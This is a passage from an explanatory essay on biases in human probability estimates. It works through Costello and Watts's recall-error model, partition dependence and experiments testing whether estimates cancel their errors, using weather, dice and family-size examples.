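| Share of these days with rain | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | |

The forecaster sometimes confuses one kind of day with another, which makes the forecasts both conservative and overconfident. They are conservative because on days with a true probability of 0.9 (a row of the table), the average forecast is only 0.78. They are overconfident because it rains on only 81% of the days with a forecast of 0.9 (a column). That figure is low because those days include 20 with a true probability of 0.5, and it rained on only about 10 of them.

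Overconfidence in the columns can occur without conservatism in the rows. In the first section's example of sampling noise, the true chance of snow is 0.05, and a person who draws ten memories at random estimates it as 0 about 60% of the time. Those estimates are overconfident, since it still snows on 5% of such days, but the average estimate over all samples is exactly 0.05.

Tests of subadditivity compare the average estimates that people give for fixed events, such as a couple having three children, so the relevant averages are along the rows. Calibration data show how far a forecast can be trusted, so overconfidence in them is not evidence against conservatism. Khaw and colleagues also note that overconfidence can reverse depending on how difficult the questions are.

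### One half or an equal share

Attneave used the term "indifference point" for the value at which overestimates turn into underestimates. For the weather estimates in the first section, this point was 0.5, because each estimate had moved one fifth of the way toward it from the true probability. Another natural candidate is an equal share for each possibility, which would be 1/4 with four kinds of weather.

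The direction of the error shows whether estimates are pulled toward one half or toward 1/4 only when an event's true probability lies between those values. For example, if estimates move one fifth of the way to the target, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 0.40 rises to 0.42 if the target is one half and falls to 0.37 if it is 1/4. Either target raises estimates for very rare events and lowers them for very common ones. A pull toward 1/4 also leaves the four estimates summing to 1, so it would not by itself produce subadditivity.

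Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found evidence that estimates are pulled toward an equal share for each event. Decision analysts, who help organizations weigh risky choices, often list events that together cover every possible outcome and ask an expert for the probability of each. The answers leaned toward a uniform distribution over the listed events, so they depended on how the analyst had divided up the outcomes, an effect Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They surmise that a typical person starts with an "ignorance prior," which gives each of n events probability 1/n, and then adjusts it too little for what they know.

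Suppose an expert believes a new product has a 0.20 chance of high sales, but gives an estimate one fifth of the way from that belief toward the equal share. If the list reads "low, medium, high," the equal share is 1/3, and the estimate for high sales is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.23. If the analyst splits high sales into "high" and "very high," those two of the four events have a combined equal share of 1/2, and their combined estimate rises to 0.26. Clemen and Ulu use a model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), where a judged probability is a weighted mixture of a person's support for the event and a term for their prior belief.

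The estimates from doctors who judged the actress with abdominal pain partly fit this account. Doctors given three items put gastroenteritis at 31%, close to 1/3, and those given six put it at 16%, close to 1/6. But they did not simply divide 100% equally, because doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%.

The family-size study does not fit a pull toward 1/n if n is the number of family sizes. A pull toward 1/10 would have left the ten averages summing to about 1, and they summed to 1.99. But each student saw only one family size, and the obvious division for that question is between couples with exactly that many children and all other couples. So n may have been 2, which would make the equal share one half.

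Wording alone can change how many possibilities people have in mind. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven. Psychologists who asked about the same event in both ways found that answers leaned toward 1/2 with the first wording and toward 1/7 with the second. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, reports that the way researchers ask for a belief shifts the answers in settings from the laboratory to sports betting and official inflation expectations, because the procedure suggests an uninformative default.

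### Doubt makes the pull stronger

If people fall back on a default when they are unsure, those who doubt their answers most should be pulled most strongly toward it. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested this with experiments on risky choices, belief formation and forecasts of economic variables. They measured cognitive uncertainty, which is how unsure people were about their own best decision. People with more of it responded less to differences in objective probabilities, and their average answers were closer to an intermediate option.

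In the model, as Beckmann and colleagues (2026) summarize it, people put more weight on a "mental default" because they are unsure what the best response is and their deliberation is noisy. An earlier version of the paper describes experiments in which Enke and Graeber manipulated both people's uncertainty and the location of the default. These manipulations provide stronger evidence than a correlation would, since people who are unsure of themselves might also differ from others in many ways, such as how much arithmetic they know.

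There is a standard argument that leaning on a default can be sensible. Suppose that a person has a noisy impression x of some quantity, such as the length of a line, and knows that lines in this experiment have an average length m. If both the noise and the lengths follow normal distributions, the best estimate is

w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w = (variance of the lengths) / (variance of the lengths + variance of the noise).

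When the noise varies as much as the lengths do, w is 1/2 and the best estimate lies halfway between the impression and the average. More noise makes w smaller and the pull toward the average stronger. People's estimates of lengths and durations do drift toward the average, and they drift further when experimenters shorten the display or add noise to it. Probabilities are not normally distributed, so the formula applies to them only by analogy. By that analogy, estimates are pulled toward the typical value of the quantity in the person's experience, which need not be 1/2 or 1/n.

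### Dice that pulled estimates below one half

Tee and colleagues (2024) tested several of these candidates at once in *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*. In five experiments, people judged the probabilities of dice rolls. The researchers varied whether the events were mostly probable or mostly improbable, and how many alternative outcomes people saw.

People who mostly saw improbable events did not give lower estimates than people who mostly saw probable ones, although they should have if estimates were pulled toward the typical probability in the experiment. The number of outcomes on display, n, also made no difference, though it should have if the target were 1/n. Estimates were biased toward values below one half, not toward one half itself.

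The remaining explanation is that people bring a target with them to the experiment. A low target would make some sense, since most specific things that could happen on a given day do not happen. This is a guess, however, because the experiments did not test where the target came from. The null result for the number of outcomes may also be less general than it looks, because Fox and Clemen's account is about people who start from ignorance, and people know a good deal about dice. Someone who can work out the chance of rolling a six has little need to start from the number of options on the screen.

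The answers also varied most below one half, whereas the formula for sampling noise, p(1 − p)/N, peaks at exactly one half. Tee and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler, in which people adjust a small sample using a prior, can produce this result if the prior leans toward low values. The biasing mechanisms in the other models they considered, including Costello and Watts's, could not.

### Tasks without an average bias

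Some experiments have found no pull on average. In a 2014 study by Gallistel and colleagues, described by Costello and Watts, people clicked a button to draw colored circles from a hidden box and kept updating an estimate of the proportion of one color. The researchers occasionally replaced the box with one that had a different proportion. Participants knew this could happen but not when. They typically noticed a change after about 12 draws, and their median estimates followed the true proportion across the whole scale.

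Costello and Watts argue that two opposite effects cancel in this task. Recall error makes an estimate of the proportion too moderate. But participants must also judge whether the latest draws are consistent with their current estimate, and the same error in that judgment pushes the estimate toward the extremes. The explanation is simple because it attributes both effects to one source of error, and it seems to imply that the effects should cancel within each person.

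In a similar task with red and green rings, Khaw and colleagues had eleven people make 10,000 draws each and paid them for accuracy. They compared each person's estimates with those of an ideal observer who applies Bayes' theorem to the same draws, and measured the slope relating the two in log odds. A slope of 1 means no distortion, a lower slope means conservatism, and a higher slope means the estimates are too extreme.

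The average slope was 1.03, but individual slopes ran from 0.41 to 1.82. For a person with no general tendency to guess high or low, the lowest slope turns an ideal estimate of 0.90 into 0.71, and the highest turns it into 0.98. Of the eleven participants, five were too conservative, five were too extreme, and one had a slope that the researchers could not distinguish from 1. People's slopes in the first five sessions predicted their slopes in the last five (a correlation of 0.59), and 10,000 draws of practice did not remove the differences between people.

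Part of the conservatism measured in such tasks can come from participants updating their estimates slowly. In the experiment by Khaw and colleagues, participants moved their slider on only about 9% of draws, so their estimates often lagged behind the evidence. A single slope fitted to everyone's estimates was 0.98 when it included all draws and 1.15 when it included only those on which a person had just moved the slider. Khaw and colleagues used the second method for the individual slopes so as not to confuse slow updating with a pull toward the middle.

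These results are hard to reconcile with errors cancelling within each person, although someone whose errors were larger in one of the two judgments than in the other could be biased in either direction. The more conservative participants also took longer between draws. That would fit Enke and Graeber's account if slowness were a sign of doubt, but slowness could equally be a sign of care.

There were only eleven participants, so the balance between the two kinds of people may be a coincidence, and Khaw and colleagues say they cannot be sure it would hold in another sample. The balance is different in other tasks. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* (2021) describes an experiment in which 22 people reported relative frequencies from a rapid sequence of displays. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, and a few did the reverse.

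## How does random recall error produce both patterns?

Estimates move toward different values in different experiments. Random recall error moves them toward one half in the simple model that Costello and Watts published in 2014, called probability theory plus noise. The model has one adjustable number, the rate at which people misread their memories. Conservatism, subadditivity and binary complementarity follow from the model in a few lines of algebra.

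### Misreading one mark in ten

In the model, each of a person's m remembered episodes has a flag for the event, and a flag of 1 means that the event happened. The person estimates the event's probability as the share of episodes whose flag they read as 1. Each time they read a flag, there is a small probability d that they misread it. The stored flag doesn't change, so they may misread different flags on another occasion.

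Costello and Watts assume that the chance of misreading a flag is the same whether the flag is 1 or 0, and the same for every event. A compound event such as "rainy or snowy" has its own flag, which the person reads once, like any other.

Suppose someone remembers 100 winter days in one town, of which 40 were sunny, 30 cloudy but dry, 20 rainy and 10 snowy, and d is 0.1. When asked about snow, this person on average overlooks 1 of the 10 snowy days and wrongly counts 9 of the 90 others. The average count is 10 − 1 + 9 = 18, so the average estimate is 0.18, although only 0.10 of the remembered days were snowy. The same calculation applies to the other types of weather.

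| Event | Days in memory | Days missed, on average | Days wrongly counted, on average | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 40 | 4 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Cloudy but dry | 30 | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| Rainy | 20 | 2 | 8 | 0.26 |
| Snowy | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Sum of the four | 100 | 10 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Any of the four, as one question | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |

For the general formula, suppose that T of the m flags are truly 1. The person reads (1 − d)T of them correctly, on average, and reads d(m − T) of the others as 1 by mistake. Dividing by m and writing P for the true proportion T/m gives

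average estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The errors don't cancel because a flag has only two values. Misreading a 1 lowers the count and misreading a 0 raises it, so the net error depends on how many of each there are. For snow, 0s outnumber 1s nine to one, so the mistakes mostly add days to the count.

In an earlier model, published in 2009, Costello placed the error elsewhere. Estimates in that model varied randomly around the correct value, so their averages were correct, and the model could not account for conservatism or subadditivity. Costello and Watts describe misread flags as one possible source of error among many, and in 2018 they used d to cover errors in processing, recall and context together.

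### From the formula to conservatism

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

average estimate − 1/2 = (1 − 2d)(P − 1/2).

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is four fifths as far from one half as the true probability is. If the true probability is one half, the average estimate is too, because the person misses as many instances as they wrongly add. The average estimate is 0.18 for snow, whose true probability is 0.10, and 0.66 for dry weather, whose true probability is 0.70. This is conservatism in the first sense, and the bias grows toward both ends of the scale, as it does in the experiments. The invented weather estimates in the opening table follow this rule exactly, with d = 0.1.

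Misreading one flag in ten has the same effect as ignoring one flag in five and tossing a coin instead, since the coin gives the right answer half the time. If d were one half, recall would be no better than tossing a coin for every flag, and the average estimate would be one half however often the event had happened. Costello and Watts therefore assume d is below one half. Under the formula, average estimates always lie between d and 1 − d, even for an event that never happens or always does.

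### From the formula to subadditivity

Now split an event with probability P into n parts that cannot occur together. Each part's average estimate contains its own d, and the true probabilities of the parts sum to P, so the estimates for the parts sum to (1 − 2d)P + nd. The estimate for the whole is (1 − 2d)P + d. The parts exceed the whole by

(n − 1)d.

The estimates for rain and snow, 0.26 and 0.18, sum to 0.44. The estimate for wet weather, which occurred on 30 of the 100 days, is 0.34. The difference is 0.10, which equals d. This difference doesn't depend on P, so the model predicts that the summed estimates for an event's parts will exceed the estimate for the whole event by the same amount whether the event is rare or common.

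For an exhaustive partition P is 1, and the sum becomes

1 + (n − 2)d,

which is 1.20 for the four kinds of weather.

A snowy day can be missed on only one question, the one about snow, but it can be wrongly counted on three, the ones about sun, cloud and rain. Splitting a category further gives the day more chances to be wrongly counted but no more chances to be missed, so the sum of the estimates grows.

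With two parts, each day is as likely to be left out of the count it belongs in as to be wrongly included in the other, so the estimates for wet and dry are 0.34 and 0.66 and sum to 1. This follows from the formula 1 + (n − 2)d with n = 2, whereas support theory assumes it. The sum is 1 only on average, because the person reads the flags again for each question and makes different mistakes.

The last row of the table looks odd because nobody thinks there is a 10% chance that a day will have no weather. Costello and Watts expect people to occasionally check an estimate deliberately, and a certain event is easy to check. The amount of subadditivity the model predicts then depends on the comparison, since the four estimates sum to 0.30 more than the judged whole but only 0.20 more than 1. The second comparison is the relevant one for experiments that compare a sum of estimates with 100%.

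### Why the parts need separate readings

The excess depends on people going back to memory separately for each part. Suppose the person instead goes through the 100 days once and sorts each into one of four piles, making some mistakes. A misplaced day is still counted exactly once, so the piles total 100 and the four estimates sum to exactly 1, however many mistakes the person makes.

Using the same remembered days for every question does not guarantee that the estimates sum to 1. Error-free counting within one sample gives coherent answers, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but recall errors can make them incoherent. For example, a rainy day could be counted as rainy when the question is about rain and as snowy when the question is about snow. The estimates sum to 1 if each day is classified once and that classification is used for every question.

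Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *Noisy retrieval of experienced probabilities underlies rational judgment of uncertain multiple events*, use a model of the sorting kind. People recall each instance wrongly with probability e, and a wrongly recalled instance goes to one of the other n − 1 outcomes. If all the others are equally likely to receive it, the average estimate is

(1 − e)P + (1 − P)e/(n − 1).

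With e = 0.1, the estimates for the four kinds of weather are about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. They are conservative but sum to 1. The error pulls each estimate toward one quarter, so the estimate for sunny days falls from 0.40 to 0.38, whereas separate readings raised it to 0.42. For n = 2, the formula is the same as Costello and Watts's.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig tested this with 96 people, who learned about lotteries by drawing outcomes from them as often as they liked and, on another day, estimated how probable each outcome was. For lotteries with three outcomes, the estimates were too high for probabilities below 0.334 and too low for those above it. For lotteries with four outcomes, the change came at 0.249. These values are almost exactly 1/3 and 1/4.

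This result is weaker support than it looks, because the instructions largely guaranteed it. People's answers for each lottery had to sum to 1, and the frequencies they had experienced also summed to 1, so with three outcomes both averaged 1/3. An ordinary least-squares line through such data must pass through the point where both equal 1/3, whatever process produced the answers. Requiring the answers to sum to 1 also ruled out subadditivity.

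The slopes of the lines were 0.64, 0.47 and 0.43 for two, three and four outcomes, where a slope of 1 would mean no conservatism. In the sorting model the slope is 1 − ne/(n − 1), so with a fixed error rate e it should instead rise toward 1 as the number of outcomes n grows. To fit the data, the typical error rate had to rise from 0.18 with two outcomes to 0.36 with three and 0.46 with four. That is plausible, since more outcomes are harder to keep apart, but it means the number of outcomes affects memory itself.

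Subadditivity also depends on the whole having its own flag. Suppose someone judges wet weather by looking at the rain and snow flags and counting the day if either seems to read 1. With d = 0.1, a rainy or snowy day counts as wet with probability 0.91, and a dry day with probability 0.19, because there are now two chances to misread it. The average estimate for wet weather is 0.30 × 0.91 + 0.70 × 0.19, or about 0.41, instead of 0.34. The estimates for rain and snow still sum to 0.44, so their excess over the estimate for wet weather shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.03. This calculation uses a variation on the model that Costello and Watts do not consider. It suggests that people should be less subadditive when a question makes them think of the whole through its parts.

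Costello and Watts later changed the assumption of a single error rate in another way, which Zhu and colleagues describe. They gave events joined by "and" or "or" a higher rate than simple events, d + Δd, because such events are more complicated to check. They did this to explain why people so often judge "A and B" more probable than A, but it also affects subadditivity. By algebra, the sum of the estimates for the parts now exceeds the estimate for the "or" event by (n − 1)d − Δd(1 − 2P). If Δd is 0.05, the estimate for "rainy or snowy" is 0.36 and the excess falls to 0.08. If the "or" event is more probable than one half, the higher rate increases the excess.

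### Fewer memories do not add bias

In the 2018 version of the model, people count instances in a random sample of their memories. Each sampled memory counts as an instance with probability (1 − 2d)P + d, so the average proportion is the same as before, whatever the sample size. Costello and Watts show that this also holds when the size varies from one occasion to the next, since every size gives the same average. Someone with d = 0.1 will estimate the probability of snow as 0.18 on average whether they sample 5 days or 500, though with 500 their estimates will vary less around that wrong value.

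If d is 0, only sampling noise remains, and the average estimates for the four kinds of weather equal the true values, which sum to 1. In *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, Tee, Sundh and Chater name two other possible sources of bias, noisy counting and a prior that people apply to small samples.

Unlike averages, median estimates can sum to less than 1 because of sampling noise alone. With samples of five days and no misreading, the medians for the four kinds of weather are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0, which sum to 0.80. The median for snow is 0 because more than half of all samples contain no snowy day. Because sampling noise can lower the sum of medians in this way, the total of 1.80 for the median family-size estimates is harder to attribute to small samples.

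The 2018 version also allows the sampled instances to be imagined. Costello and Watts cite evidence that remembering past events and imagining future ones are very similar processes. If so, the same account covers questions about events a person has never seen, such as whether a particular patient will live another ten years.

### If one mistake is more common than the other

Costello and Watts treat missing an instance and wrongly counting a non-instance as equally likely. Nothing about memory requires this, and what follows is a derivation that drops the assumption. Let people miss instances at rate u and wrongly count non-instances at rate v. Then

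average estimate = (1 − u)P + v(1 − P) = (1 − u − v)P + v.

Recall errors pull estimates toward the value of P that this formula leaves unchanged. Setting the estimate equal to P and solving gives v/(u + v), which is one half only if u and v are equal. If people overlook instances more often than they imagine them, this value is below one half.

Adding up the estimates for an exhaustive partition of n parts gives

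1 + (n − 1)v − u.

The estimates for two complementary parts sum to 1 + v − u, so binary complementarity holds only if u = v. The estimates for n parts sum to (n − 1)v more than the estimate for the whole. This excess doesn't depend on u, so subadditivity comes only from wrongly counted instances. Overlooking instances lowers the estimates for the parts and the whole in the same proportion, so forgetting alone would make every estimate too low without making them subadditive.

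Suppose that u is 0.15 and v is 0.05, so the target is one quarter. The estimates for the four kinds of weather are then 0.37, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.13, which sum to 1, while those for wet and dry are 0.29 and 0.61, which sum to 0.90. If u is 0.05 and v is 0.15 instead, the four estimates sum to 1.40 and the pair to 1.10. Redelmeier and colleagues found a confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.04 for the sum of the probabilities of surviving and dying in hospital, which is consistent with a difference between u and v of at most about 0.06.

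Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the two rates are equal. The dice experiments in *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* found a pull toward values below one half, which would happen if people missed instances at a higher rate than they wrongly added them. Tee and colleagues used the answers from four earlier experiments, in which people repeatedly judged probabilities, to infer the prior that would best account for them. This prior was close to symmetric around one half. They found nearly the same thing in two new experiments where the probabilities to be judged were not spread evenly around one half. The two sets of results may be closer than they look, because a person whose estimates move one fifth of the way toward 0.4 would give estimates for an event and its negation that sum to 0.96, which is easy to mistake for 1.

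### The target decides whether the parts add up

The argument does not really need misread flags. Suppose only that, for whatever reason, estimates lie some fraction of the way from the true probability to a target t, so that

average estimate = wP + (1 − w)t,

where w is the weight on the true probability. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* mixes support for an event with a prior belief in the same way. In the model of Costello and Watts, w is 1 − 2d and t is one half. Adding up n parts of an exhaustive partition gives

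w + (1 − w)nt,

which is more than 1 when t is greater than 1/n, and exactly 1 when t equals 1/n.

This separates conservatism from subadditivity. The table applies w = 0.8 to the winter days with three different targets. In the last column, the target for each kind of weather is its base rate over the whole year. The example assumes base rates of 0.55 for sun, 0.25 for dry cloud, 0.15 for rain and 0.05 for snow.

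| Event | True probability | Pull toward 1/2 | Pull toward 1/4 | Pull toward the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Cloudy but dry | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Snowy | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In all three columns, the person gives too little weight to what they remember of winter, but only the estimates in the first column are subadditive. Base rates and equal shares each sum to 1 across an exhaustive partition, as do the true probabilities, so mixing either with the true probabilities cannot change the total. Conservative estimates are therefore not necessarily subadditive.

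If the target t is the same for every event, two complementary estimates sum to w + (1 − w)2t, which equals 1 only if t is one half. With t at one half, the estimates for any partition into three or more parts sum to more than 1, and each extra part adds the same amount. So binary complementarity and a constant target are together enough to produce subadditivity. Any process that shifts estimates toward one half has this effect, including the Bayesian sampler's adjustment for small samples, and the sums alone are not enough to distinguish such processes.

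Equal shares can also lead to subadditivity. The experts in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* saw the whole list of events, but people asked about one part at a time may think only of that part and its negation, as the students in the family-size study perhaps did. The four weather estimates then sum to 1.20. On this reading, listing the parts together removes the subadditivity.

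It's not certain how reliably people behave this way. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported the idea that judgments depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, but the effect depended more on context than the replicators had expected.

### How much error the experiments would require

The formulas can also be solved for the error rate that would produce the published sums. Koehler's flu judgments are conditional probabilities, which the 2014 model does not cover, so for these rows the calculation assumes that memory contains only the patients with the same symptoms.

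| Result | What the model predicts | Error rate d required |
|---|---|---|
| Three natural causes of death, 0.73 against 0.58 for the whole | excess of 2d | 0.08 |
| Koehler, three strains, first experiment, 1.20 | 1 + d | 0.20 |
| Koehler, three strains, second experiment, 1.24 | 1 + d | 0.24 |
| Koehler, three strains, third experiment, 1.42 | 1 + d | 0.42 |
| Heart attack patient, four outcomes, 1.64 | 1 + 2d | 0.32 |
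| Ten family sizes, 1.99 | 1 + 8d | 0.12 |

These rates differ a good deal, but that is not a problem in itself. Different people judged different things, and the error rate should be higher for material that is harder to remember. Koehler's third experiment was the hardest and requires the highest rate.

Random error can also produce conservatism in the second sense, as in the poker chip problem. Costello and Watts (2018) assume that people judge how well a bag fits the 8 red and 4 black chips by imagining many draws of 12 chips from it and counting how many contain exactly 8 red ones. In their model, people misread the color of each imagined chip with probability d. If d = 0.1, a chip from the mostly red bag counts as red with probability 0.66 instead of 0.70, and a chip from the other bag with probability 0.34 instead of 0.30. The bags then seem more alike than they are, so the evidence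 seems weaker. The odds favoring the mostly red bag come to about (0.66/0.34)⁴, or 14 to 1, instead of nearly 30 to 1.

That is a probability of 0.93 where the correct answer is 0.97, so the error makes estimates conservative, but not conservative enough. Edwards found answers between 0.7 and 0.8, which would require an error rate of roughly 0.29 to 0.37. People would have to misread about one imagined chip in three, which is a lot of error when they only have to notice whether a chip is red or black.

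A more serious problem is that a constant error rate d can produce the total for the heart attack patient, but not the four average estimates that make it up. Under the model, an average estimate can never be below d. The physicians' total of 164% requires d = 0.32, so none of their four averages should be below 32%, but their average for dying during the admission was 14%. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for the total, 134%, requires d = 0.17. Only about 13 physicians answered each question, so the 14% is itself uncertain, but the gap is large.

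The family sizes show the same mismatch. With d at 0.12, the model predicts that the students' estimates for the six sizes from 4 to 9 children would total at least 0.74, but they totaled only 0.54. More of the excess came from the common sizes than the model allows.

The patients with conflicting symptoms in Koehler's third experiment raise a different difficulty. Estimates for these patients summed to 1.50, which random recall error can produce only if d = 0.5, when reading a flag is no better than tossing a coin. People's estimates would then have averaged one half for every strain, whatever the symptoms.

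Random misreading might still explain the students' estimates better if the error rate depends on what people are likely to confuse. Someone trying to remember couples with three children might easily include a couple with two, but would hardly ever include a couple with nine. The sizes next to the most common one would then gain the most mistaken instances, and the largest families would gain few, which is closer to the students' estimates. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig allowed for this in their lottery experiment by making errors more likely between outcomes of similar value. They found signs of it in 30 to 40% of people, but it changed the predicted estimates very little. However, the lottery payoffs were drawn at random, which may not be the best way to look for this effect, and the researchers note that other lotteries could show larger differences.

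## Do estimates obey probability theory once the error is cancelled out?

Solving for the error rate after the fact cannot show that recall error pushed a sum above 1, because almost any sum above 1 corresponds to some error rate. Costello and Watts found a stronger test that requires neither the error rate nor the true probabilities, which researchers rarely know when people judge things like the weather. If every estimate contains the same error, the errors should cancel in some combinations that add and subtract estimates. On average, those combinations should match probability theory even when every estimate in them is biased.

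### Combinations in which the error cancels

Moving all the terms in the rule for overlapping events to one side gives

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0,

which holds for every pair of events, however they are related. Now replace each probability with the average estimate under the model, (1 − 2d)P + d. The four separate d's enter as d + d − d − d and disappear. What remains is (1 − 2d) times the left side above, which is 0.

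Of the 100 days in the first section, 20 were rainy, 24 had dark mornings, 16 had both and 28 had at least one. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 0.26 for rain, 0.292 for a dark morning, 0.228 for both and 0.324 for either. All four are too high, but 0.26 + 0.292 and 0.228 + 0.324 both equal 0.552, and probability theory requires these two sums to be equal.

Other combinations should leave a known amount of error. The 20 rainy days divide into 16 with a dark morning and 4 without, so in probability theory

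P(A and B) + P(A but not B) − P(A) = 0.

Here d + d − d leaves one d, so the average should be exactly d. In the example, 0.228 + 0.132 − 0.26 = 0.10. This is subadditivity for an event split into two parts. Splitting the 28 days with rain or a dark morning into three parts (both, only rain, only a dark morning) leaves 2d, which in the example is 0.228 + 0.132 + 0.164 − 0.324 = 0.20.

Costello and Watts used these predictions to challenge the view that people judge probability by rules of thumb, or heuristics, that ignore probability theory. On that view, the biases in four separate judgments would cancel only if heuristics distorted each judgment by the right amount, and there is no obvious reason they would.

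The cancellation also occurs without misread memories if estimates move some fraction of the way toward any fixed target. The constant this adds to each estimate still enters twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so the first combination still averages 0, whether the target is one half or one quarter. A result of 0 is therefore consistent with both recall error and an adjustment for small samples, and Zhu and colleagues used identities that contain conditional probabilities to distinguish them. For the combination to average 0, the same pull must act on every event, including events joined by "and" or "or".

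### Two experiments on Irish weather

Costello and Watts first used answers that Costello had already collected from 83 people. These people judged how likely seven kinds of Irish weather were, such as cloudy, cold and sleety, and did the same for 12 pairs of them, joined by "and" and by "or". About half the people gave the probability of each kind of weather on a random day, and the rest said on how many of 100 random days it would occur. Each person's answers gave one value of the four-term combination for each pair, 996 in all.

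The average was 0.66, with each estimate made on a scale from 0 to 100. If the 996 values were independent, the standard error (the typical chance error in such an average) would be about 0.86, so chance alone could easily explain the difference from 0. The average was this close to 0 even though people were biased. In 49% of cases they judged "A and B" more probable than one of its two parts, which it can never be. People who often made this mistake had averages no further from 0 than anyone else's.

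In the second experiment, 66 students judged nine pairs of weather events, and also judged "A but not B" and "B but not A". Their six answers for each pair yield eight combinations, with 594 values of each. The labels come from Costello and Watts.

| Label | Combination of estimates | Predicted average | Observed average (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
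| Y | A + (B but not A) − B − (A but not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
| Z1 | A + (B but not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.37 |
| Z2 | B + (A but not B) − (A or B) | d | 22.51 |
| Z3 | (A but not B) + (A and B) − A | d | 26.50 |
| Z4 | (B but not A) + (A and B) − B | d | 26.23 |
| Z5 | (A but not B) + (B but not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |
| Z6 | (A but not B) + (B but not A) + 2 × (A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.72 |

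The four combinations that should equal d were within 4 points of one another, and the two that should equal 2d were near 50. The two that should equal 0 were off by almost 4 points each, in opposite directions. Costello and Watts averaged all the values of X and Y together and got −0.01.

Pooling X and Y does not explain why their averages differ from 0. The model predicts 0 for each separately, and errors of opposite sign offset each other when averaged, whatever their cause. If the 594 values of X were independent, their average would be more than three standard errors from 0. Each student supplied nine of them, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence for a difference from 0 is weaker than that.

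The eight results are also less independent than they look, because all of them come from the same six answers. Adding up the terms gives

Z5 = Z1 + Z3 = Z2 + Z4, Z6 = Z3 + Z4, X = Z2 − Z3, Y = Z1 − Z2.

Under any theory, if Z1 to Z4 are equal, X and Y must be 0 and Z5 and Z6 must each be twice as large as any of Z1 to Z4. The doubling is therefore not separate evidence for the model. The experiment tests whether Z1 to Z4 are equal, and they nearly were.

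By the same equations, Z1 + Z3 should equal Z2 + Z4, but the published averages give 51.87 and 48.74, so at least one average must be wrong. Costello, Watts and Fisher later listed the averages for each pair of events in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*. They give Z1 for windy and cold weather as 0.56, but the other entries for that pair imply about 0.28. With 0.28 instead, Z1 averages about 22, Y is close to 0 rather than 3.82, and the pooled average of X and Y is about −2. The published pooled average was probably close to 0 only by accident. The broader result still holds, because splitting an event adds about 25 points to people's estimates, while the balanced combinations differ from 0 by at most 4.

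### Do people misread one memory in four?

Taken at face value, an average of 25 points means that d is 0.25. Costello and colleagues call that unreasonably high. They note that the values are skewed, with a median of 0.2 and a peak around 0.1, and that an error rate of about 0.1 best fit another set of judgments. But the model's prediction is about the mean, and the totals in subadditivity studies are mostly sums of means too, so 0.25 is the value to use when comparing the model with those totals.

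Koehler's first two flu experiments required similar error rates, 0.20 and 0.24. Other results are much smaller than a rate of 0.25 would predict. At that rate, the estimates for the ten family sizes should sum to 3.00, but they summed to 1.99. The summed estimates for the three natural causes of death should exceed the estimate for the single category by 0.50, but the excess was 0.15.

Costello and Watts later gave events joined by "and" or "or" a higher error rate, d + Δd, which might explain the difference. All the Z combinations contain such events. Costello and colleagues show that the expected value of Z3 then becomes d + 2Δd[1 − P(A)]. If d is 0.10, Δd is 0.15 and A has a probability of one half, the expected value is 0.25. Family sizes and causes of death have simpler descriptions, so judgments of them would reflect only d, which is 0.10. But this explanation assumes that "and" more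 than doubles the rate of misreading.

The extra error also spoils the exact cancellation. The same algebra gives X an expected value of

2Δd[P(A) + P(B) − 1],

which is 0 only if the two probabilities sum to 1. In the first weather experiment they nearly did, on average across the 12 pairs, so the prediction is only about 2 points below 0 even with a Δd of 0.15. For two events with probabilities of 0.1 each, the same Δd predicts that X will be about −24 points. An experiment on pairs of rare events would therefore show whether the extra error is real or whether the addition rule holds as well as it did for these weather pairs.

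The results for individual pairs also fit the model poorly. Z5 contains only compound events, so the model gives it the same expected value, 2(d + Δd), for every pair. But it ranged from 0.38 to 0.47 in the five pairs that included icy or sunny weather, and from 0.55 to 0.67 in the other four. The standard error of each value is about 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People seem to make more error about some events than about others, which fits the uneven rates in the subadditivity studies but not a model with one or two fixed rates.

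### Random variation and the conjunction fallacy

The most famous departure from probability theory concerns individual answers rather than averages. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. More than 85% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The first statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The disjunction fallacy is the similar error of judging "A or B" less probable than A alone or B alone.

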